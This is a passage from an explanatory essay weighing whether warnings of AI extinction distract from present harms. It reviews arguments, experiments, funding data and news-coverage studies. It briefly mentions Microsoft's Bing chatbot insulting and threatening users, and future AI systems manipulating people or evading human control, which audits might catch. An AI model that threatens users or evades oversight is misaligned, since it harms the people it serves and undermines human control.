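The argument about rules is the more convincing of the two because it does not depend on how people divide their attention. A law against open release has the same side effects however much time legislators also spend on bias. The argument about attention is weaker because, even if attention is finite, extinction could draw it away from cryptocurrency or football rather than from biased software. Fear of one danger from AI might even make people more curious about the others.

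Richards and colleagues also claimed that prioritising extinction may hinder work on known harms, but not the other way round. This claim seems to depend on their view of how extinction would happen. They thought a superintelligent AI would need people until machines had taken over mining, chipmaking, power supply and much else, and that each step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene. Meanwhile, defences against today's AI-written scams would also be a start on defending against an AI that was better at manipulation. Someone who expects less warning has little reason to accept the claim.

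Their conclusion was milder than *Nature*'s. They wanted some research on the risk of extinction to continue, but argued that this risk should not be given the same priority as pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

### Whether the warnings help AI companies

*Nature*'s editors wrote that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". They also thought it fuelled a race between nations that could end in AI-powered weapons and war. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that people on different sides of the debate suspected industry leaders of exaggerating the threat to seem both all-powerful and responsible. In 2026, critics were still calling such warnings marketing.

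Sam Altman's behaviour gave some support to the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* pointed out that he signed the extinction statement soon after suggesting that European regulation might force OpenAI to leave Europe. The proposed rules dealt with present concerns about copyright, privacy and police use of AI. The timing suggests that Altman found it easier to warn of a speculative danger than to accept rules that would bind his company, but it does not show that his signature weakened those rules.

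Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tested the reasoning more systematically. They listed the effects that critics attribute to extinction talk and asked whether each one existed, whether extinction talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. One of these effects was greater investment in AI. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction was responsible. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear, and more investment could also pay for work on present harms.

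Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper is not neutral. Its explanation for the investment boom still seems right, but some of its other replies are weaker. To cast doubt on the idea that companies steer debate towards the future, Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini system "unacceptable". They also cite whistleblowers' complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators. But a company could apologise for a faulty product and silence its staff while still preferring to discuss the distant future.

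The claim about regulation is puzzling. Frightened people tend to want more regulation, which is why, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. A better version of the claim is that companies prefer rules for hypothetical future systems to rules for products they already sell. That is plausible, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that such rules could in principle distract from current harms, but they did not find political leaders taking that approach.

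The industry was also divided. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay, was a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions distract from more immediate problems, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction by superintelligence an absurd use of the public's time. If extinction talk were simply good for business, these executives would have had reason to welcome it.

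The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accepted part of the critics' case. According to Meyer, he called the fear of extinction unscientific and warned that the regulation wanted by people who held it could create a cartel of approved AI companies. But he drew the opposite lesson from the critics, that everyone should build AI as fast as possible. Showing that extinction talk protects large companies therefore does not settle whether governments should do more about bias.

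### Who gets heard

The complaint about a narrow group has better evidence. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the AI hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 and found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. In June 2023, Whittaker had told the news site Context that the industry might have too much influence over its own regulation, and that meaningful rules would come when the people most at risk built power and made demands.

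The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her colleagues made a similar case in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker said that technology leaders are mostly white men without disabilities, and that few people in the industry need to worry that a biased algorithm will deny them a loan, a job or parole. She thought this affected which dangers they noticed. She also objected to their leading public debates on ethics, because they have a financial interest in the outcome and no formal training in ethics.

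It is less clear that talk of extinction gave these people their influence. Jecker's group cited a Stanford analysis of the scholarly literature on AI ethics, in which authors from the technology industry produced 71% more publications than academics between 2014 and 2022, before the pause letter and the extinction statement. Industry witnesses also dominated the Senate's first hearing in the series, even though the senators asked mostly about near-term harms. Companies have money, staff and technical knowledge that legislators want, so much the same people would probably have been involved even if everyone had stopped mentioning extinction.

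### How unlikely a disaster must be before people can ignore it

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied to the editorial within a month. Both men had held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, and argued that near and distant dangers can make each other worse. For example, if algorithms that make phones addictive are damaging people's mental health, society will find it harder to deal with every other threat.

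People can worry about both AI bias and extinction, but that doesn't settle whether talk of extinction distracts institutions from present harms. A legislature has limited time, so time spent on extinction risk may leave less for bias.

Price's main argument was that anyone who wants to set the risk of extinction aside, including *Nature*'s editors, bears a very heavy burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing a real one would be the worst mistake of all. Safety engineers, he wrote, work on the principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. He called this "big bang, low bar". Hospitals follow the same logic when they test many healthy people with chest pain so that they miss very few heart attacks. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. In each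 case, who has to prove what depends on which mistake would be worse.

Price used commercial aviation to suggest how low the acceptable risk should be from an AI that might threaten the species. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, or 36.5 million a year. If three flights a year end in a serious accident, the rate is about one in 12 million, which Price rounds to one in 10 million. He called this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

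AI researchers' estimates are far above that limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A 5% risk is 500,000 times Price's limit, and at that rate airlines would have 5,000 serious accidents a day.

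Nobody can check the 5% figure against past cases, and many of the researchers may have been guessing. But Price's limit is so low that even a critic who strongly distrusts the figure can end up with an estimate above it. If a critic gives the 5% estimate one chance in 10,000 of being right and otherwise puts the risk at zero, the critic's overall estimate is 0.05 × 0.0001, or one in 200,000, which is 50 times Price's limit.

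The same arithmetic makes the principle look too demanding, because anyone could use it to stop any technology by describing a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story by Nick Bostrom. In the story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward later. Pascal doubts him, but the reward is so large that even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest seems to make the deal worthwhile.

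Price thought this objection reasonable, and answered that in practice people should look at the expertise of whoever is raising the alarm. He also thought it irrelevant to AI at present, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This limited point seems right, because a one-in-20 chance of death justifies action even without astronomical stakes.

Richards and colleagues had made their own version of the objection, comparing fear of AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the safer bet because hell is infinitely bad. They pointed out that an asteroid could kill everyone, yet societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because an impact is unlikely. They also suspected that most AI researchers privately considered extinction a remote prospect, since they kept working in the field and did not want governments to ban it. The survey is evidence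 against that suspicion, because at least half the respondents who answered the question put the chance at 5% or more.

So both sides accept that people should weigh how bad an outcome is by how likely it is, but they disagree about the likelihood. They also disagree about how much harm a false alarm does. In Price's comparison with hospitals, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary heart test, which does little harm. But Richards and colleagues feared that rules written for superintelligence could protect monopolies, and Lazar and colleagues had earlier worried about strengthening the leading companies. If they are right, the comparison understates the harm of a false alarm about AI.

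Price's argument also does not refute the distraction hypothesis, because talk of extinction could be entirely justified and still take time away from biased software.

### Work that helps with both

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, volunteers who had helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures, said in August 2023 that the objection they heard most was that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They answered in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that present harms and extinction risk share some causes.

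One cause of both present harms and possible future ones is that developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. For example, a health-care system meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most used past spending as a measure of need. Because American health care had historically spent less on black patients, the system underestimated how ill they were. A much more powerful system with a slightly wrong objective could do correspondingly more damage.

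The other cause is competition without accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with automated risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Its demands for repayment pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expected the same pressures to make organisations hand more and more decisions to AI, including economic and military ones.

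They proposed four measures:

- Democratic control over the computing power and data that go into AI, including monitoring of who uses large amounts of computing power and for what.
- Independent audits of AI companies, which had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might later catch systems evading human control.
- Human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI for very risky purposes such as lethal autonomous weapons.
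- More money for safety, transparency and research on social effects, much of it public money for groups outside the industry.

Audits are the most persuasive example, because an inspector with access to a company's systems can look for more than one kind of fault. Monitoring large amounts of computing power is a weaker example, since a tax office can ruin families with software that needs very little computing power. Swoboda and colleagues describe another trade-off, in which removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce present harms but, on some theories of existential risk, would do nothing to reduce that risk. Brauner and Chan claimed only that the two kinds of work overlap enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

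Richards and colleagues agreed with much of this, including that work on present problems would make extinction less likely. They differed from Brauner and Chan mainly over whether anyone should mention extinction to get that work done.

### Experiments with news headlines

For nearly two years after the editorial, people argued about whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but they had little direct evidence of its effect on audiences. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) then reported three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

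Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts on a single topic: the existential risks of AI, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

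Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix two things, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted their p-values for the number of tests. The table gives the main effects they reported for the existential-risk headlines. A plus sign means that the headlines raised the rating.

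| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
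| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm, at least on the five-point scale. Six of the other seven effects were positive, although only one of those six was statistically significant after adjustment. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, all seven should have been negative.

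The exception is the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the adjusted significance threshold. This fits the distraction hypothesis, since a biased hiring tool may seem less serious when compared with human extinction. But the fall did not recur in the larger Study 3, where the estimate was slightly positive. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely among the people in Study 3.

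Unlike Study 2, Study 3 had no British participants, and each person rated every statement instead of one from each category. Chance is still the most likely explanation for the difference between the two results.

In every group in Study 3, people thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. But they rated their impact about equally. This is strange if they took the existential outcomes literally, and suggests that many were not using the scale to compare numbers of deaths.

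The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction hypothesis, in which a person who reads about extinction stops caring about bias. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because a participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a voter or a minister has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked about petitions, but they tested for distraction using the three kinds of rating. In a press release from the University of Zurich, Hoes worded the finding carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present ones.

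Five headlines are also very little exposure. In March 2026, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an hour-long event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares had co-written. Soares gave a short talk and then answered questions from Kestin and the audience. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Sixty per cent of those who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Most of the audience was already worried before the event, and the speaker was one of the researchers. Still, the results show that sustained argument can change people's estimates of the risk. The survey did not ask about present harms, which could have made it a test of whether talk of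 extinction distracts from them.

### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues argued that extinction talk had not pushed out other concerns, relying partly on a late-2023 analysis that looked for signs of distraction outside the laboratory. Its author worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics. If talk of extinction had drawn attention away from present harms after the spring of 2023, the author reasoned, the effect should appear in Google searches, social media followings, grants and new policies.

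Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the spring, by 0.5 and 1.0 standard deviations. But interest in AI in general was growing, and interest in these subjects might have grown even more without competition from extinction. The author used a statistical model to try to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally.

Interest in extinction had an effect indistinguishable from zero on ten of the 14 search topics in the model. More interest was associated with more searches for Emily Bender (0.4 standard deviations) and the Algorithmic Justice League (0.3), but with fewer for copyright (−0.3) and AI ethics (−0.1). Perhaps journalists who covered the extinction warnings asked well-known critics for a reply but said little about the harms those critics studied. But four results are too few to support that theory, and many people search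 for copyright for reasons unrelated to AI.

The author also had limited trust in the model. It assumed that no hidden factor affected interest in both extinction and the other topics, but the author thought such factors probably existed. On Twitter, Bender, Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan all gained followers unusually fast during or soon after the burst of extinction coverage, so the coverage at least did not stop them from getting attention.

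The grants are the most direct evidence on Buolamwini's worry about resources. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave her Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's DAIR Institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. On 1 November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

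These figures make an immediate collapse in funding very unlikely. As the author recognised, they do not rule out a slower effect, because foundations can take many months to approve a grant and longer to change their priorities. Some funders might also have given money because they feared that the extinction debate would distract from present harms, in which case the warnings would have increased funding for work on those harms.

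On policy, the author noted that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, but counted the agenda of Britain's Bletchley Park summit as some evidence that talk of extinction was crowding out present harms. Overall, the author found some reason to think that such talk had not yet reduced attention or resources for present harms, but called each line of evidence weak.

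The author also came to think that the question mattered less than people supposed. Critics object to extinction talk because they consider the danger unreal or unknowable, and its defenders persist because they consider the danger large. If they could agree on the size of the risk, they would have little reason to argue about distraction. This is mostly right, but it understates how much the question matters, because people are not close to agreeing on the risk, and funders and governments have to divide their time and money in the meantime.

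### Legislators, funders and editors

When Hoes and Gilardi published their results, Narayanan said that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". In May 2023 he and two co-authors had denied that avoiding extinction was an urgent priority. He had changed his mind about distraction more than a year before the study appeared. He distinguished between distraction's effect on individual opinions and its effect on the coalitions that lobby for policy, and he did not think the policy effect had materialised either. He wrote that since Biden's order the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

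His opinion carries weight because he had been on the other side of the debate, but nobody has measured what he describes nearly as precisely as the headline experiments measured their effects. An experiment that ends within minutes cannot show how a Senate committee divides its hearings over several years, and a few months of grants cannot show which applications a foundation would have approved without the extinction statement. Counting the laws passed on present harms misses any bills that legislators dropped or never wrote.

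*Nature*'s editors and Whittaker were mostly worried about these institutional effects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published in September, treats them as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. The review accepts the Zurich experiments as evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract individuals, but not as evidence that it leaves funding, expertise and regulators' attention unaffected.

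Legislators can discuss both kinds of danger in one meeting. At a congressional roundtable in April 2026, one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another asked whether the law should ban AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. The discussion also turned to existential concerns, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office. But raising a concern takes much less time than passing a law, so one meeting reveals little about which concerns Congress will act on. Editors' choices are easier to study because researchers can count what newspapers printed.

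## What news coverage emphasised

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found almost three times as many opinion pieces about short-term AI risks as about long-term ones in leading Swedish newspapers. The paper's starting point was an impression that much media attention since the pause letter had gone to long-term risks. Similarly, people who say that talk of extinction crowds out present harms often believe that it took over the news after ChatGPT.

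The researchers searched a newspaper archive for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between 1 January 2000 and 25 October 2023. They found 318, but most mentioned AI only in passing, and 74 focused on it. Three academics, trained in economics, computer science and political science, divided the 74 between them and read them with the bylines removed. They counted an article as about risk only if risk was part of its core argument. They classed the risk as short-term if the article dealt with a concrete problem "here and now", and as long-term if it dealt with hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence.

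By these rules, 31 articles were about short-term risk, 11 were about long-term risk and 32 were about neither. Bruinsma and colleagues' table therefore shows that 42 of the 74 articles had a core argument about risk, although their text says that most did not. The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023. Articles about short-term risk increased the most, and those about long-term risk increased more modestly.

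A small group of people wrote the 11 articles about long-term risk. Academics wrote ten, two of them with co-authors from industry, and the other came from industry. One mathematician wrote four of the 11. Politicians and campaign groups wrote none. Computer scientists wrote 13 articles about short-term risk and none about long-term risk, which is surprising because many of the best-known warnings of 2023 came from computer scientists such as Hinton.

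The sample is small and comes from one country, and opinion pages may differ from news pages. Bruinsma and colleagues do not report how often two coders would have agreed about the same article. Their rule also mixes timing with certainty, as definitions of long-term risk often do.

One of the coders, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the 74 articles, so her colleagues coded those. In February 2023 the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten* published a piece accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it ran one of Johansson's articles, under a headline that translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". The distraction argument had therefore reached Swedish readers a month before the pause letter.

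### More warnings, many of them vague

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) studied ordinary news on a much larger scale in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free English-language news sites, such as the BBC, Fox News and *The Times of India*. The articles date from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, about six months either side of ChatGPT's release.

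The researchers used "frame" in a linguist's sense, which is narrower than Entman's, to mean a standard situation that a word brings to mind, along with the roles in it. The verb "warn", for example, brings to mind a speaker and a topic of the warning. Software labelled about 420,000 frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The researchers then selected the types of frame related to danger, including deception, weapons and crime.

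Danger-related frames rose from 1.76% of all frames before ChatGPT to 2.19% afterwards. The share of articles with at least one such frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share of frames about warnings tripled. The overall shift was modest, but coverage grew from an average of 132 articles a month to 842. (The abstract describes this as a tenfold rise, but the monthly averages imply a little over sixfold.) Multiplying the monthly averages by the share of articles with danger-related frames gives about 50 such articles a month before ChatGPT and about 377 afterwards. A regular reader could have seen over seven times as many alarming articles, although the typical article changed much less.

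A danger-related frame can present AI as either the threat or the protection against it, so two annotators read 400 sentences with such frames, half from before ChatGPT and half from after. One found that AI was the source of danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses, such as email fraud and cheating in exams, but broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one annotator's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

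The vague threats make it hard to say how much of the alarm was about extinction. A journalist who wrote about "the risks of AI" may have been thinking of fraud, while a reader who had just heard about Hinton's resignation may have thought of human extinction. The dataset ends the day after the extinction statement, so it misses nearly all coverage of the statement. It also leaves out paywalled newspapers such as *The New York Times*. The researchers found articles through Google, which may favour recent ones.

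*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers the period before ChatGPT in more detail. Three graduate students coded 208 articles on AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Nine in ten articles concentrated on the present. Over half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, and a quarter mentioned bias, marginalisation or inequality. Only five mentioned fears of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

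In 2020, scholars told Chubb and colleagues that extreme stories dominated public talk of AI. Coverage in these three newspapers a year or two later does not fit that claim. Words such as "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and journalists who used them tended to be critical. The scholars may have been thinking of films or other newspapers, and the 208 articles come from a year when coverage had dipped. The articles do not show what the same newspapers published in 2023, but they suggest that extinction had previously received almost no coverage, so even a small share of later coverage would have been a noticeable change.

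### How often extinction came up

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos made the most direct count in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). They gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise every negative effect the articles mentioned. The model found negative effects in 16,312 articles from 27 countries, then sorted the effects into categories that the researchers had developed by coding 1,060 of them by hand.

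| Category | Share of articles on harms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, help with weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Carbon emissions, water use |

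Existential risk ranked fifth of the six categories. It appeared in roughly 1,180 articles, about one in 14 of those that mentioned any harm and under 3% of the original sample. Economic risks appeared in 25.3% of the articles on harms, and discrimination in 13%, nearly twice the share for existential risk.

The ranking is inexact, partly because it leaves out six of the researchers' 12 categories, including ethical risks and risks to do with power. In those six, GPT-4o found less than 70% of the effects that people had identified. It also put 14.6% of the hand-coded effects in plainly wrong categories. Correcting the sorting errors could move existential risk up or down a place, but would be unlikely to make it the dominant concern, because societal risk's share is seven times as large.

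The table also splits catastrophic risks across categories. Help with building biological weapons counts as content safety, though it could lead to mass death, while a loss of control that causes a war counts as existential. The table is therefore a better guide to how often journalists raised extinction and loss of control than to how often they raised catastrophe in general.

Existential risk came up somewhat more often in right-leaning outlets (9.1% of articles) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). It was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and least common in Africa. The differences are small, and societal risk was the most common type in every region.

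### Politics and other national differences

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined national and political differences more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They covered the same period, January 2022 to October 2024, and found 12,385 articles on AI's negative effects from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. This time GPT-4o sorted the effects into seven existing categories. Its match with hand-coding scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 in the 27-country study.

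News coverage differed most between countries in which present harms it emphasised. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. They were the largest category in the United States, at 37.3%. In Britain and Australia, the largest category was deliberate misuse of AI, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, at 38% or slightly more.

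These categories cannot show how common talk of extinction was, because they group it with everyday failures. An article about a chatbot with weak safeguards and one about the end of humanity would both count as "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that appeared in a fifth of the American articles. In the researchers' examples from this category, left-leaning American outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots and right-leaning ones about annihilation and loss of control. This suggests a political difference, but the researchers did not count how often each topic occurred.

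The American results also suggest that "present harms" covers more than one political cause. Discrimination and toxic content featured in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. But the right-leaning outlets were often covering bias against conservatives, or Google's Gemini system depicting the founding fathers as people of colour. The left-leaning outlets covered stories such as mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, or police who wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Both count as coverage of biased AI, but lawmakers responding to them would write very different laws. Right-leaning outlets supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles, so their percentages are the least certain.

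Much coverage of AI was about neither kind of risk. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, collected 56,468 Korean news articles that mentioned generative AI, published between January 2023 and June 2024. They used software to group sentences by topic, and the six largest topics all concerned business, technology or the stock market, including one on the chipmakers Samsung and Hynix. However, these six topics cover less than 12% of the sentences, and grouping by topic can miss risks that journalists mention within business stories.

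A third approach is to look for recurring ideas instead of counting subjects. João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen did this with *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*, from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, all three newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They also treated AI's arrival as inevitable but its course as undecided. Magalhães thought this served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who wanted to resist the technology.

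This is consistent with the low counts from the 27-country study, because a comparison can recur in all three newspapers and still appear in a small share of their articles. It can also appear in an article about something else, such as one that opens by comparing AI to the atomic bomb and then discusses copyright.

### A forum that already worried about extinction

Even people who had been discussing extinction for years wrote more about present dangers. LessWrong, an online forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, has long been a centre for arguments about superintelligence. One analysis covered 884 LessWrong posts from November 2021 to November 2023 on AI risk and alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Software compared each post with example sentences about "abstract" risks, such as a superintelligence that turns all matter into paperclips, and "tangible" risks,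 such as people using existing chatbots to write malware.

The share of posts that leaned towards tangible risks rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after. Most posts still leaned towards abstract risks, so the forum's emphasis still differed greatly from the newspapers'. Many posts mixed the two, so dividing them into two groups is rather crude.

"Tangible" risk centred on criminals and terrorists misusing AI, rather than on employers using biased software, so it differs from what AI ethics researchers would call "short-term" risk. The software that classified the posts matched human coders 85% of the time, but it was tested on only 40 posts. Still, the change was in the opposite direction from the supposed takeover. ChatGPT gave people who worried about distant systems something they could test, and many of them wrote about it.

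### Why the impression can differ from the counts

None of the studies supports the belief that most news about AI, or even most news about its harms, was about extinction. But many people probably believe something weaker. When they say that extinction "took over", they may mean that it was on the front page, that famous people were talking about it, or that it was everywhere for a few weeks. The counts provide much less evidence about these claims.

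The researchers gave a front-page story the same weight as a short item that few people read. This works better for measuring what newspapers publish than what readers notice. People also choose what to look at. Kim and Jung cite a 2024 study by Schwarz of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI, which found that videos that put more emphasis on threats to society attracted more views and comments. Extinction is an extreme threat to society, so coverage of it might attract more attention too, though the finding also covers milder threats.

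Ryazanov and colleagues found that articles quoted people more often after ChatGPT's release and mentioned executives and political leaders more. They also cite earlier research by Brennen and colleagues on 30 years of American and British news, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. When so few people get so much of the attention, one of them changing his mind, as Hinton did in May 2023, can change what experts as a group appear to think.

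Averages over long periods can also hide short peaks. The 27-country study reports one figure for all 34 months it covers. If the number of articles on harms had been the same every month, and existential risk had featured in 40% of them for two months and in 5% for the other 32, the average would have been about 7.1%, almost the same as the actual 7.2%. Existential risk could therefore have dominated coverage briefly in May and June 2023 and still ranked fifth overall. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research by Xian and colleagues that found spikes in English-language news coverage around major AI breakthroughs and policy debates, so some bunching is likely.

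Many articles mention both kinds of risk, and researchers classify them differently. The Swedish coders gave each article a single label, based on its core argument. Allaham and colleagues let an article count in several categories, so the percentages in their table add up to about 115. An article about the pause letter could easily have begun with the loss of civilisation and then discussed propaganda and jobs. Under Allaham and colleagues' method, it would have counted once as existential and once as societal, even if readers remembered only the beginning.

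This overlap matters for the distraction hypothesis because an article about extinction that also mentions job losses further down may draw some attention to present harms as well as taking some away. The Zurich headline experiments are consistent with that possibility. To test it on real news, researchers would need to measure how much space each risk received within an article, and whether coverage of present harms fell when coverage of extinction rose.

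### The gap after October 2024

The largest weakness of this research is its age. The table shows, for each study of news or opinion pages, how much of the period after the extinction statement of 30 May 2023 it covers.

| Study | Period | Time covered after the statement | Does it count extinction separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | None | Yes, among the costs of AI |
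| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022 to May 2023 | One day | No |
| University of Manchester | June 2020 to September 2023 | Four months | No, it describes recurring ideas |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | January 2000 to October 2023 | Almost five months | No, it is part of "long-term" |
| Kim and Jung | January 2023 to June 2024 | 13 months | No |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | 17 months | Yes, with loss of control |
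| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | January 2022 to October 2024 | 17 months | No |

*Method, Mind, and Morality*, a paper published in August 2026, still described the body of large-scale research on how people talk about AI as relatively small. The gap is partly unavoidable, because researchers have to wait for a period to end, collect and code the articles, and publish the results. But AI has changed a great deal since October 2024, so a count from the GPT-4 period is weak evidence about the news in 2026.

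Some newer figures exist, but they mostly measure other things. Felix Simon, in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language news outlets and found that AI featured in about 10% of all stories from January 2025 to June 2026, while climate change featured in about 2%. With that much AI coverage, even a small share about extinction would mean a great many articles, and present harms could still get more coverage.

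For the Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), researchers hand-coded 498 articles, all about AI in Danish companies. They recommended that journalists use a wider range of sources, check in practice whether AI delivers what people promise, and give more space to its limitations. CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) draws on 6,006 articles from 500 outlets between January and June 2026. The company chose to study three subjects more closely: military uses of AI, a backlash among young people and the role of chief executives.

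The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that continuously tracks news of AI incidents and hazards. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, also from the OECD, divides these reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that some are gaining attention relative to others. This is useful for comparing coverage of different present harms, but less suited to comparing it with coverage of extinction risk, since a monitor of incidents and hazards will tend to miss an interview in which a scientist predicts human extinction.

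Little research has measured how much general news coverage since October 2024 has focused on extinction compared with present harms. Single events can attract a lot of attention, as one resignation did in September 2026, after the Simon and CARMA samples had ended.

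## How governments divided the risks, 2023 to 2026

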